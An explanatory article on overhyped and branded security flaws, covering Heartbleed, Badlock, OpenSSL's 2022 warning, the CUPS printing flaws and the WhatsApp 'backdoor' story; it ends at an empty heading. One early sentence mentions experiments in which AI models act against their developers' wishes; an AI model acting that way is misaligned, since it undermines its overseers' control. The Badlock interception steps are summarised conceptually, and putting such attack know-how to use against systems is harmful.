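# Overhyped and Branded Security Vulnerabilities and the Cost of Crying Wolf

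## How security flaws are disclosed, scored and named

A security vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software, hardware or a communications protocol that lets someone break a security rule, such as by reading another person's password or running a program on a machine they have no right to use. Most flaws are published as a number and a few lines of text in a catalogue, and few people outside the security industry hear of them. Since 2014, some people who find flaws have announced them with a catchy name, and often a logo and a website. Flaws announced this way are usually called branded vulnerabilities.

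Some branded vulnerabilities deserved the attention they received. Others were minor, unusable, or exploitable but with no known attacks. False alarms waste time and may also make people slower to respond to the next warning (the cry-wolf effect). People now raise the same concern about experiments in which AI models act against their developers' wishes.

### From discovery to patch

Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes disclosure as a loop in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and who else should have it, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Waiting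 keeps the details from attackers while users have no defence, and the deadline pushes the vendor to act on the report.

Heartbleed, the flaw that started the fashion for names, went through this process in April 2014. It was a bug in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Neel Mehta of Google found it and reported it to the OpenSSL developers. Three engineers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a testing tool. *The Heartbleed Bug*, the website Codenomicon built for the flaw, states that they discovered it on 3 April and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, which began verifying it and contacting vendors. Other people published the details before the centre had finished. OpenSSL released its fix, or patch, on 7 April, the day the flaw became public.

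A patch protects only the people who install it, so CERT/CC puts the vendor's update in the middle of the disclosure process rather than at the end. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, used to allow time for installation. From 2021 it gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix, then another 30 for the fix to spread. It has since ended the extra 30 days, because attackers with AI tools can now work back from a patch to the flaw almost at once (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). From February 2027 it will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028, 30 days after. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), vendors already get only seven days when an attack is under way. From January 2027 they will get 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 for the rest. Both organisations argue that if one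 AI model can find a bug, another probably will too, so flaws no longer stay secret for three months.

### The number and the score

At some point during disclosure, the flaw gets a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue that the American organisation MITRE has run since 1999. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160. It briefly had a second number because two teams had found it, but Codenomicon asked people not to use that one.

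A CVE number identifies a reported flaw but certifies very little about it. Companies can register to number the flaws in their own products. For software that no registered body covers, a finder can get a number from a body of last resort, which does little or no checking, according to Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) in *Confusing Value with Enumeration*. They traced 1,803 CVEs that researchers had claimed as their own discoveries in academic security papers between 2020 and 2024. For 34 percent, they could find no confirmation or fix from the software's maintainers, and maintainers had openly disputed 52 of the CVEs. A maintainer's silence does not prove that a flaw is imaginary, since some projects are abandoned, but having a CVE number is weak evidence that a flaw matters.

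Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reported that one count of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, and identified AI-assisted searching as the main cause of the increase.

To rank these flaws, defenders use CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The score reflects how hard the attack is to carry out and how much damage it would do. The US standards agency NIST long added its own score to every entry. In April 2026, after submissions had risen 263 percent in five years, it stopped routinely scoring entries that the numbering body had already scored (NIST, 2026).

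A high score is easy to misread as a high chance of attack. An attacker also needs an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw. Researchers often write one as a proof of concept, only to show that an attack is possible. A flaw counts as "exploited in the wild" only when there is reliable evidence that someone has used it against a system without the owner's consent.

*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's threat analysts had counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August. Even if all 141 had been among June's 1,300, attackers would have exploited only about one in nine of those severe flaws, as far as Google knew by the end of August. The security company VulnCheck counts more exploited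 flaws, but its total is still only about 1.4 percent of all flaws disclosed. Silvanovich points out that a flaw's severity does not change the odds that attackers will discover it, only what happens to users if they do.

### Heartbleed: a loud alarm that was right

OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS has an optional "heartbeat" feature for checking that a connection is still alive. One side sends a short message and states its length, and the other side sends the same message back. The faulty versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the message plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2014) contrasted this fairly mundane coding error with the intricate cryptographic attacks of the preceding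 years.

Codenomicon's engineers tested Heartbleed on their own servers, from outside and without a password, and obtained user names, passwords, emails, business documents and the secret keys for their security certificates. The keys were the most serious loss, because anyone who holds them can impersonate the site and may be able to decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Each request yielded at most 64 kilobytes, but an attacker could repeat it without limit. The attacker only had to contact the server, without intercepting and altering traffic between two other parties as in a man-in-the-middle attack. The attack left nothing unusual in the server's logs. The bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL since March 2012.

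On 8 April, the day after Heartbleed was disclosed, Krebs on Security (2014) reported that more than half a million sites were vulnerable, including Yahoo's, and that people were already trading an easy-to-use exploit online. Durumeric later estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that up to half of all popular encrypted sites had been exposed. Schneier on Security's *Heartbleed* used the word "catastrophic". Troy Hunt, a security writer, thought the flaw was quite possibly less serious than many were saying, and admired its branding.

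Durumeric's research team searched stored traffic from two American laboratories, a computing institute and a decoy server for attempts to exploit Heartbleed. SecurityWeek reported that they found none in traffic up to 7 April. The first attempt they found came from a machine at the University of Latvia, 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure. The recordings covered only certain periods, and Threatpost noted that they could not rule out earlier, quieter attacks on chosen targets. A week after disclosure, the Canada Revenue Agency announced that someone had used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers.

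### Why finders name flaws

The name Heartbleed was a play on "heartbeat", for a bug that bled memory. Codenomicon gave the bug a question-and-answer website and a professionally designed logo, and waived its rights to the logo so that anyone could print it. Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) traces the later habit of branding vulnerabilities to this launch. Within months, a researcher joked that a serious new flaw in the Bash command shell was "not big until there's a logo", and another researcher responded with a logo and the name ShellShock. Two years after Heartbleed, the people behind Badlock published its name and logo before the details of the flaw.

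One argument for naming flaws is that a name like Heartbleed is easier to remember than an identifier like CVE-2014-0160. Names also bring credit to the finder, which serves as marketing if the finder is a security company. Cobb (2015), writing for IBM, treated notoriety as a large part of the reward. Gee (2015), in *Why I hate named vulnerabilities*, complained that the launch of a flaw called Venom had involved a secret press briefing as well as a logo and website, though he did not object to the research itself.

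Branding also affects managers' decisions. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told Axios that firms without a mature way of setting priorities fix branded flaws first, because customers and partners ask about them and the firm wants to appear in control. Whether that is good depends on the flaw. A security team that has spent months asking for time to install updates may finally get it. But a speaker on Truth in IT described cases in which a flaw makes the television news and executives demand action before anyone has assessed the risk.

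Security Boulevard's *Stop Naming Vulnerabilities* (2022) argues that the buzz around a flaw rarely has anything to do with its severity, and that security teams lose credibility when they pass on alarms that come to nothing. Cobb worried that a finder might hold back a disclosure until the artwork is ready. Red Hat, which sells and maintains Linux software, granted that the names Spectre and Meltdown had made the flaws easier to discuss but doubted that the names had improved the repairs. Names can also backfire on the finder, because some experts came to scorn any flaw that had one. Packet Storm's *CERT CC Launches Twitter Bot To Give Security Bugs Names* mentions major bugs that people played down solely because they had names.

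In CERT/CC's view, marketing a flaw does not make it technically worse, but it draws attention that can force a vendor to give the flaw higher priority. CERT/CC answered "Maybe" to the question of whether this is good or bad for security.

### Vulnonym and the search for neutral names

In 2020 CERT/CC used a Twitter bot called Vulnonym to give each new CVE a name made of an adjective and a noun, such as Arbitrary Albatross. Leigh Metcalf, a CERT/CC researcher, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* that a name should help people remember a flaw without implying how frightening the flaw is.

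According to SecurityWeek's *CERT/CC Seeks to Remove Fear Element From Named Vulnerabilities*, the bot generated names using the Cantor depairing function, which turns one whole number into a unique pair of whole numbers. The function reverses the formula n = (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b, which gives every pair (a, b), counting from zero, its own number n. For example, 7 can only come from the pair (2, 1). The bot can then use one number in the pair to choose an adjective from a list and the other to choose a noun.

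Random words still have meanings, however. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* opened its argument with Terrible Meteor, the first name its writer had seen on the feed. Other names suggested the wrong product. Filthy Python was a flaw in video-conferencing software that did not use the Python language, and Hazy Bit, which sounds like a processor flaw, was a bug in an antivirus program. CERT/CC's procedure for replacing offensive names did not address misleading ones. Neutral names can also be uninformative. The bot gave the name Brisk Squirt to a high-risk flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which nobody could have guessed from the name.

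The larger objection is that finders who want publicity have no reason to accept a dull name. CERT/CC replied that it fully expected researchers to keep naming their flaws, and that the bot was really only a test of whether names are easier to remember than numbers (reproduced in Vumetric's *CERT/CC*, 2020). In 2015 a blogger at the security company Fortinet had already suggested letting people choose the names but giving them rules, borrowed from the World Health Organization's new guidelines for naming diseases. The Christian Science Monitor illustrated why disease names matter with the example of Egypt, which in 2009 ordered the slaughter of 300,000 pigs in the belief that this would help stop swine flu.

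### Three ways an alarm can fail

"Overhyped" covers three quite different failures, and different evidence settles each.

Sometimes a reported flaw does not exist, because the finder has misread the code or mistaken intended behaviour for a bug. Other people can check the report by examining the software. The maintainers are usually well placed to do this, but they also have a stake in the result.

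Some flaws are real but less serious than announced. A flaw reported to let an attacker take over a machine may only crash a program. Or the attack may work only if the attacker already has extensive access, such as an administrator's password. Heartbleed, by contrast, required only a connection to the server. To judge such a flaw, someone has to reproduce the attack and record every condition it depends on.

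Sometimes an attack works as described but remains theoretical, meaning that researchers have described it or shown it in a laboratory but it has no known real victim. Evidence that nobody has used an attack is always incomplete. Heartbleed attacks left no trace in ordinary logs, and Durumeric's team could look for earlier ones only because a few networks happened to have kept recordings of their traffic. Attackers may also ignore a technique when it is new and take it up years later.

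## Badlock and later warnings issued before the details

On 22 March 2016 SerNet, a German IT company, announced that it had found a severe flaw in Windows and in Samba, a free program that lets Linux and Unix machines share files with Windows ones. The flaw already had a name (Badlock), a logo and a website, but SerNet withheld the details until the patches came out on 12 April. eWeek's *Badlock Bug Looms Large as April Deadline Nears* (2016) noted that earlier branded flaws had received their names when the details came out. Anyone with the skill could therefore check those claims at once, but only a small circle could check SerNet's during the three weeks before the patches.

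Badlock proved to be a real flaw that could give an attacker control of a company's entire Windows network. But the attacker first had to intercept traffic between an administrator and a central server, and there is no public record of anyone using Badlock in a real attack.

### Ten months of repair

Samba's developers ran into the problem in June 2015, at a Microsoft event where software makers test their products against each other. Codenomicon, whose engineers had helped to find Heartbleed, was there with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds malformed data to programs until something breaks. According to Red Hat, which also had people there, the discovery began with one odd packet from the fuzzer. The packet exposed errors in how Samba handles remote procedure calls, the messages by which one computer asks another to run a function, such as resetting a password.

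Stefan Metzmacher, a Samba developer who worked for SerNet, reviewed the first repairs and kept finding more faults. In *Badlock*, Metzmacher (2016) counted about 20 kinds of problem in four parts of Samba. He then wondered whether an attacker could also weaken a protected connection in other companies' software, and found that this was possible on Microsoft's servers. He wrote a private exploit that copied a Windows network's whole account database, including its secret keys. On 31 July 2015, he and another Samba developer, Jeremy Allison, reported the flaw to Microsoft.

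Metzmacher proposed a very simple change to deal with the urgent problem, but according to heise online's *Badlock*, Microsoft needed a long time to check that it would not break legitimate programs. More ambitious changes failed Microsoft's tests, and the two sides postponed them. Meanwhile, Metzmacher audited the rest of Samba's protocols and found more holes. He estimated that he put about three months' work into security problems up to February 2016, then fitted another two months' work into March. He and Microsoft had chosen 12 April because it was one of Microsoft's monthly patch days.

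### Three weeks of guessing

SerNet's chief executive, Johannes Loxen, registered the Badlock web address on 11 March. SerNet's *Severe bug announcement* (2016) asked administrators to mark the release date, predicted that exploits would follow soon after, and mentioned the company's own edition of Samba.

Many people guessed that the flaw was very serious. Brian Martin, writing as jericho in *Bad Luck Over The Upcoming Badlock Vulnerability?* (2016), took the promise of quick exploits to mean remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine over a network. He bet that the fault lay in SMB, the protocol Windows uses to share files. Sophos' *Badlock revealed* (2016) admitted that staff at the security company had also assumed the worst, imagining a leak like Heartbleed or a self-spreading worm like Code Red and Slammer in the early 2000s. Chris Wysopal of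 Veracode was more careful. He said in a Wired article, preserved as CyberCureMe's *Hype Around the Mysterious ‘Badlock’ Bug Raises Criticism*, that the flaw could be anything from another Conficker, a worm that had infected more than nine million machines, to nothing very serious.

The name misled people too. Some thought "lock" referred to Samba's file-locking code and searched it for errors. Metzmacher had written that code, which fed suspicion that he had planted a bug or kept one secret until SerNet could profit from it. But SerNet had picked the name mostly because the web address was free, heise online reported. The central flaw also affected Microsoft's servers, whose code Metzmacher had not written, which does not fit the theory that he planted it.

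SerNet did have a commercial interest, though, because it sold Samba support. Loxen wrote on Twitter that marketing for the company was "a side effect of course". Threatpost noted that SerNet had since deleted a number of similar tweets. Loxen had also hinted on Twitter that the flaw could give an attacker administrator-level privileges on a local network, which was close to the truth and much less frightening than an internet worm.

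### How the attack worked

Companies usually group their Windows machines into a domain, where a central server called the domain controller checks passwords. The controller keeps the accounts in a database called Active Directory. Anyone who can change that database can log in as any employee.

Programs talk to the controller through remote procedure calls. At the start of each connection, the two sides agree on a level of protection. At the level called CONNECT, the user proves their identity once and nothing protects the messages that follow. SIGN adds a check that nobody has altered a message, and SEAL encrypts it as well. Windows machines normally ask for a protected connection, but an attacker in the middle could change what they asked for. heise online described the attack in roughly these steps:

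1. An administrator logs on to a Windows machine. The machine contacts the controller and asks for the service that copies directory data between controllers. Nothing checks these first messages for tampering.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and changes it to ask for a different service, the Security Account Manager, which manages users and their passwords. The attacker also removes the request for protection.
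3. The attacker passes on the administrator's proof of identity. Nothing ties that proof to the original connection, so the controller accepts it.
4. The attacker now has an unprotected connection to the controller in the administrator's name, and can send any command through it.

The attacker had to switch services because the copying service refuses unprotected connections. The account manager accepted them.

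The attacker could use that connection to read the password database, change every user's password or create new administrator accounts. heise online described how a criminal could scramble all the passwords in a large company and demand payment to restore them. Metzmacher called the result "a full takeover", because whoever controls the domain can run programs on every machine in it. An attack could therefore lead to remote code execution, as Martin had guessed, but an attacker could not launch it from just anywhere on the internet.

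### Getting into the middle

The attacker had to intercept and alter traffic between the administrator's machine and the controller while the administrator was logging in. According to heise online, the attacker first had to break into the company's network and gain administrator rights on one machine there. Rapid7's *On Badlock for Samba (CVE-2016-2118) and Windows (CVE-2016-0128)* argued that anyone in that position probably had better attacks available. Ullrich (2016), in *BadLock Vulnerability (CVE-2016-2118)*, saw "no reason to rush this one" and pointed out that a VPN, which encrypts all traffic between two points, would block the attack.

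Others thought this understated the danger. Intruders often start with one ordinary employee's machine and then try to gain higher privileges, almost always targeting Active Directory first, according to botgadget's *Yes, Badlock bug was shamelessly hyped, but the threat is real* (2016). In *Improving DCERPC Security*, Metzmacher (2016) thought it "not that unlikely" that someone would break into an unpatched router and intercept traffic from there. Michael Gray of Thrive Networks said in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft, Samba Patch “Badlock” Vulnerability* that an attacker could also infect a laptop over public Wi-Fi and wait for its owner to bring it into the office.

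These scenarios are plausible, and an intruder had much to gain, since controlling one well-placed machine could lead to controlling the whole domain. But getting between two particular machines on a network is harder than getting inside it, and the intruder then had to wait for an administrator to log in.

The danger also depended on how a company used Samba. In *Advice on CVE-2016-2118*, Samba developer Bartlett (2016) answered an administrator whose Samba servers left password checking to a Windows controller. Such servers probably did not sign their file traffic, because signing slowed them down, so they had always been open to interception. Bartlett thought the new protection against interception mattered almost entirely to people who used Samba as the domain controller itself, but he still recommended the patch.

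### Eight flaws and two ratings

Microsoft (2016) rated Badlock Important, one step below its top rating of Critical. Red Hat's *Badlock Security flaw in Samba* (2016) gave the central flaw the same rating and used "critical" for the related Samba flaws, whose individual ratings ran from Moderate to Critical. Softpedia (2016) reported that Red Hat disagreed with Microsoft and considered the issue critical, but the two companies were mostly using the name "Badlock" for different things.

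There were seven of these related flaws, so Samba users faced eight CVE numbers where Windows users faced one. The Register's *Bug hype haters gonna hate hate hate* (2016) explained each one. CVE-2015-5370 covered the errors found with the fuzzer, which could crash Samba and, in unlikely circumstances, let an attacker run code. Two other flaws let an interceptor strip the protection from logins and from directory queries. Another let an attacker pose as a different computer and obtain sensitive information about its sessions. Samba also failed to check whether a server's security certificate was valid, ignored in some cases a setting meant to make signing mandatory, and left signing off by default when it acted as a client.

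Red Hat's engineers objected that most outside analysts had read the CVE descriptions and scored each flaw in isolation. But most of the code affected by the other seven flaws relied on the component that contained CVE-2015-5370. Someone intercepting traffic might use that flaw to take over a Samba program that runs with full control of its machine, then use the machine's credentials to approach the domain controller, or wait for an administrator. The engineers are right that attackers combine flaws, but their example still requires the attacker to intercept traffic first, and they conceded that the conditions were hard to meet.

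The numerical scores also differed. SerNet's website gave Badlock 7.1 out of 10, according to piyokango's *Badlock (CVE-2016-2118/CVE-2016-0128)についてまとめてみた* (2016). CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Windows and Samba may allow spoofing of authenticated users ("Badlock")* (2016) gave it 8.8 on an older version of the CVSS scale. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the site that people accused of hype published the lower score.

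The update to Samba 4.4 changed 227 files and added 14,582 lines, and Samba 4.2 needed 440 separate patches. Red Hat's engineers presented figures like these as a sign of how deep the vulnerabilities went, but the figures are weak evidence about Badlock itself. About half of the basic set of 200 patches dealt with a different vulnerability, CVE-2015-5370, and the essential repair for Badlock was to make two services refuse unprotected connections. Most of the changes came from a general clean-up of Samba, which was worth doing but stopped some guest logins from working and some machines from communicating properly with their domain controller. The Samba team fixed those faults on 2 May.

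### The other bugs patched that day

Microsoft released 13 security bulletins on 12 April and rated six Critical. LevelBlue's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, April 2016* (2016) singled out a flaw in the Edge browser that let an attacker insert code into any website a user visited. Its author complained of having spent most of the article on Badlock instead, and argued that administrators had been checking their firewalls for file-sharing traffic when they should have been making sure their browsers would update.

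Attackers were already using two of the other flaws. Both were in Windows' graphics software, and Redmondmag's *Badlock Security Vulnerability* (2016) considered the bulletin covering that software the most critical of the day. Each flaw on its own was rated Important, the same as Badlock, according to Qualys' *Microsoft Windows under active attack*. *Threat Actor Leverages Windows Zero-day Exploit in Payment Card Data Attacks* (Kizhakkinan, Wang and colleagues, 2016) traced the use of one of them, CVE-2016-0167, back to 8 March, two weeks before SerNet's announcement. A criminal group had emailed malicious Word documents, mainly to shops, restaurants and hotels, in a campaign with more than 100 victim organisations in North America. The group used the flaw to gain full control of a limited number of machines.

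Like Badlock, that graphics flaw was useful only to an attacker who already had some access, in this case the ability to run a program on the machine. Criminals used it anyway, because they could get that access with a Word document and a careless click. They did not need to intercept anything or wait for an administrator.

There were more urgent repairs to make that day, but it is harder to establish whether Badlock delayed any of them. Michael Gorelik of the security company Morphisec told SecurityWeek that IT teams could not keep up with the number of patches, and that "being misled by those crying wolf can do real harm". Neither he nor LevelBlue offered figures on patching. On Windows 10, Microsoft delivered each month's fixes in one package, so anyone who installed it because of Badlock also got the graphics repair. On older versions the fixes came separately, and an administrator could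 have installed the Badlock fix first. The wasted preparation is the more convincing harm, though nobody seems to have measured that either.

SerNet answered its critics on the Badlock website, writing that branding a bug creates awareness, that its main goal had been "to give a heads up", and that there was a thin line between drawing attention to a severe flaw and overhyping it. Metzmacher said SerNet thought the public should know the date because such a large set of changes was coming. He added that he had worked mostly alone for months, and that the announcement had finally interested more Samba developers and their employers in testing the patches. Red Hat's engineers accepted that the hype had made top managers at many companies pay attention, but thought it would have been unnecessary if those companies had already taken security more seriously.

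### No known attack since

SerNet had predicted that exploits would circulate "in no time" after the patches came out. Threatpost reported that neither SerNet nor Microsoft knew of any attack on release day, and SerNet kept its own proofs of concept private. Rapid7 promised to publish exploits for Metasploit, its toolkit for testing defences, and to update its article when they were available. The article, last revised in August 2017, still lists none. Cybersecurity Help's *Man-in-the-middle attack in Samba*, a database entry for the flaw, also lists no public exploit.

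No public exploit for Badlock has appeared in a decade, which is a long time for a flaw in nearly every company's Windows network. This fits Rapid7's view that attackers in the right position had easier options. Someone may still have used Badlock without being noticed. Metzmacher had shown that a working exploit was possible, other skilled people could have built one by studying the patches, and an intruder acting through an administrator's login might be hard to tell from the administrator.

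Some of the mockery of Badlock went too far. The bug was named the most over-hyped of 2016 at the Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for the best and worst of the year. Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Most Over-Hyped Bug* (2016) dismissed it as "a Denial of Service bug", meaning one that only knocks a service offline, and left out the serious part, the takeover of the domain. Grooten (2016), in *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names*, was fairer. He thought SerNet deserved credit for the discovery and embarrassment for the marketing, and that security professionals should have looked past the campaign for technical details or expert advice, though he acknowledged that both were missing.

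### OpenSSL's week of notice in 2022

On 25 October 2022 the OpenSSL project, which maintains the encryption library that contained Heartbleed, announced that it would release version 3.0.7 on 1 November to fix a flaw it rated critical. The project had hardly ever used that rating, and many people expected another Heartbleed.

The release fixed two flaws, CVE-2022-3602 and CVE-2022-3786, which OpenSSL rated High, one step below Critical. Both were in the code that reads email addresses inside security certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. A specially made address could make OpenSSL write past the end of the memory set aside for it. The first flaw let an attacker control four of the extra bytes, which might in principle be enough to run code. The second let an attacker write only full stops, which was enough to crash the program.

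An attacker had to get a victim's program to connect to a malicious server, or find a server that requested certificates from its visitors. The faulty code ran only after the program had checked who signed the certificate, so the attacker also needed either a recognised authority to sign the malicious certificate or a program that continued after the check failed.

OpenSSL lowered the rating because of tests that several organisations ran on the first flaw during the week of notice. Many modern systems have protections that would stop this kind of overflow from running code. On some versions of Linux, the four bytes landed in memory that the program was not yet using and had no effect. OpenSSL knew of no attacks when it released the fix, and none had been documented by 2025.

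### The Linux printing flaws of 2024

The warning about Linux in September 2024 was more alarming and less specific. Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher, wrote on X on 23 September that he had found a way to run code on all GNU/Linux systems without a password. He added that Linux suppliers had confirmed a severity of 9.9 out of 10, but he did not name the software at fault. He had planned to publish the details in October, but his report leaked and he published on 26 September.

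The flaws were in CUPS, the usual printing system on Linux. One of its components, cups-browsed, listened for printers announcing themselves on the network and accepted any machine that claimed to be one. An attacker could send it a single message that made the victim's computer add a fake printer with a command hidden in its description.

The command ran only if somebody then printed to the fake printer, and it ran with the limited rights of the printing service, well short of full control of the machine. The attacker also had to find a computer that was running cups-browsed and accepting messages on network port 631. Many servers do not print and had no reason to run cups-browsed, and Red Hat's systems left it off by default.

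At publication, the four flaws each scored between about 8 and 9, and Red Hat rated them Important. Margaritelli wrote that, based on the impact, he would not have called it a 9.9. Still, scans found tens of thousands of machines exposed to the internet. Strangers soon began probing for them, but no well-documented break-in had followed by 2025.

### What early notice gave defenders

Dan Kaminsky, one of SerNet's sharpest critics, had issued an early warning himself. In 2008 he announced a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and planned to withhold the details for a month. Many operators had already installed patches by then, but a security firm accidentally published the details two weeks later, and someone had an exploit by the end of that day. In *this was not what i had in mind*, Kaminsky (2008) argued that partial disclosure makes sense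 only as a call to action, and warned that a longer gap before full disclosure gives people more time to sell products to a frightened public.

Badlock did badly by that standard. Kaminsky asked what administrators were supposed to do for three weeks, other than applaud or guess the flaw. He feared that the hints would lead attackers to Badlock, or to a similar bug nearby, before any patch existed. He also thought that a public date would leave Microsoft and Samba no room for delay if testing turned up a problem. No early attack is known, and both patches arrived on time. His worry about the fixed date looks more justified in hindsight because Samba's release had faults, although Samba had tested the patches heavily and might have missed those faults even without a fixed date.

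Others saw some value in advance notice. Andrew Storms of the consultancy New Context told people not to chase the hype, but he also told Softpedia that advance warning helps security teams that otherwise go from one interruption to the next. Wysopal thought notice made sense for a flaw that was widespread, easy to exploit and high-impact. Badlock was widespread and potentially severe, but it was not easy to exploit.

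In practice, SerNet's warning gave administrators a date for the patches. This was of some use to people running Samba, who could arrange staff and downtime for an unusually large update. It was of very little use to Windows administrators, who already expected patches from Microsoft on that day of the month.

OpenSSL's warning was more useful because it identified the software. Only the 3.0 series had the flaws, and many systems still ran the older 1.1.1. A company could spend the week listing which of its products and servers used version 3.0, and it still needed that list after the rating fell. Outside testers also had time that week to discover that the flaw was less dangerous than OpenSSL had thought.

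Margaritelli's warning gave defenders the least information they could act on. An administrator could block the attack in minutes by switching off cups-browsed or closing port 631 to outsiders, but only after learning that the problem was in the printing software. Naming CUPS earlier would also have helped attackers, so he had a reason to withhold the name, but there was little reason to issue a public warning without it.

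Even a careful warning tends to raise expectations. In October 2023, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, gave eight days' notice of a flaw rated High. SonicWall's *Details Matter* describes a surge of anticipation that owed much to the popularity of curl and Stenberg. Saying early what access an attacker needs can limit this. SerNet could have said on its website in March that an attacker needed to intercept traffic on the local network. That would have ruled out a worm while telling attackers very little about where to look.

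## Alarms that were wrong on the facts: WhatsApp in 2017 and VLC in 2019

Badlock and the later flaws announced in advance were real, but two other alarms got more basic facts wrong. In January 2017 the Guardian reported that WhatsApp, a messaging app with more than a billion users, had a "backdoor" that allowed snooping on encrypted messages. The behavior it described was a deliberate choice by WhatsApp about what to do when someone changes phones. In July 2019 some news sites advised people to uninstall VLC, a free media player, because of a flaw that the current version did not contain.

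### Why WhatsApp re-sent messages

Since April 2016 WhatsApp had encrypted all messages end to end, so that only the sender's and recipient's phones could read them. Each phone creates a public key and a private key. The sender's phone gets the recipient's public key from WhatsApp's server and encrypts the message with it. Only the private key, which never leaves the recipient's phone, can decrypt the message.

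This works as long as the server hands out the right public keys. A dishonest server could hand out its own key, read each message and pass it on, in a man-in-the-middle attack. Two users can check for this by comparing a 60-digit code outside the app, though WhatsApp's owner, Meta (2023), concedes that this is cumbersome.

Keys also change for innocent reasons. EFF, an American digital rights group, gave the example of Alice, who sent Bob a message just after he had dropped his phone in a lake. The message waited on the server, encrypted with a key that no longer existed. When Bob installed WhatsApp on a new phone, the app created a new key. WhatsApp's server sent this key to Alice's phone, which automatically re-encrypted the message and sent it again. Alice then saw a notice that Bob's key had changed, but only if she had turned on security notifications, which were off by default. Signal,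 a smaller app that uses the same encryption protocol, required Alice's approval before re-sending anything.

Tobias Boelter, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, realised that WhatsApp's server could falsely indicate that Bob had a new phone by announcing a key that the server controlled, then read whatever Alice's phone re-sent. Alice would find out only after the messages had been re-sent, or not at all if her notifications were off.

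In its defence, WhatsApp said that automatic re-sending saved millions of messages from being lost. Meta later said that tens of thousands of keys change every minute, which is tens of millions a day. Nearly all of these changes must have ordinary causes, such as a new phone or a reinstalled app, and if the app interrupted people each time, they would learn to click "yes" without reading.

Moxie Marlinspike, who developed the encryption protocol, gave a less obvious reason in *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (2017), written as moxie0. WhatsApp had designed the app not to reveal to the server which users had notifications turned on, so an attacker who controlled the server risked getting caught whenever they targeted someone. If the app blocked messages only for users who had chosen notifications, the attacker could identify those users and target everyone else. This is a good argument against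 EFF's suggestion that WhatsApp offer stricter behaviour as an option, but not against making it the default for everyone.

Signal was itself moving towards WhatsApp's approach. In November 2016 it had added an optional mode that told users about a new key without blocking their messages, and it planned to make this the default for new users (moxie0, 2016, *Safety number updates*). But Engadget's *Signal tests changes to how users verify secure contacts* (2017) described a revised version that still held back a message sent around the moment the key changed, until the sender approved it. That addressed Boelter's concern without blocking every conversation after a key change, so WhatsApp's choice was defensible but not the only practical one.

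### What an eavesdropper needed

The most direct attack required control of WhatsApp's server. An outsider might instead take over the target's phone number by stealing the SIM card or abusing SS7, the system phone companies use to route calls and texts. According to Ars Technica, anyone who wanted more than a single message also had to keep the target's phone off the network for hours or days while messages piled up.

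Even then, the attacker got only undelivered messages. Once a message showed the two ticks that confirm delivery, the sender's app would not resend it. Open Rights Group's *Let's save 'backdoor' for the real thing* pointed out that police who wanted one person's messages could hack the phone more cheaply and with less chance of detection. If WhatsApp had used the trick on many people, messages would have gone missing and many users would have received notices about changed keys.

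In 2025, Fischer, Keil and colleagues noted in *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* that there was still no public evidence that WhatsApp had ever tried to intercept its users' messages in this way. A few carefully chosen interceptions could have escaped notice, but widespread interception would have been hard to hide.

### Boelter's case and the Guardian's

Boelter had told WhatsApp about the problem in April 2016. In *The downsides of no key verification* (2016), he reported that WhatsApp said it knew about the issue and was not actively working on a change. He was not sure what to call the problem, and titled a short talk *A Backdoor (/Bug?) in WhatsApp*. After the Guardian published its story, he defended the word "backdoor" to Ars Technica, saying that he had originally thought the problem was no big deal, but then wondered why WhatsApp had not fixed it. He told DW, in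 *Security flaw leaves WhatsApp open to snooping* (2017), that people sending very sensitive information "should definitely be worried", because a government could order WhatsApp to intercept their messages.

Boelter had some support. EFF called the behaviour "certainly a vulnerability" and did not recommend WhatsApp to people whose safety might depend on a single message. In *Thoughts on WhatsApp E2E Encryption* (2017), Simone Margaritelli (evilsocket), who raised the alarm about Linux printing in 2024, described it as a vulnerability that leaked sensitive information and was impatient with the argument over whether to call it a "backdoor". Boelter also objected that WhatsApp's code was secret, so outsiders had to trust the company about what the app did. Fischer and colleagues made the same point in 2025.

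Ars Technica, on the other hand, thought most experts would not call the WhatsApp issue a vulnerability. But it and EFF both rejected the term "backdoor", which usually means secret functionality for getting around security. WhatsApp openly notified users of key changes if they had opted in.

The Guardian had asked WhatsApp for a response before publication and printed it. The newspaper replaced the word "backdoor" within eight hours but continued to defend the story. Four days later, an assistant editor called it "rock solid", according to a critic's timeline (Ceglowski, 2017, *Is The Guardian Backdoored?*). In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the newspaper said it had reported "a verified vulnerability". EFF roughly agreed, but a vulnerability did not justify the original headline or the warnings about threats to freedom that remained in the article.

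### Leaving a safer app for a worse one

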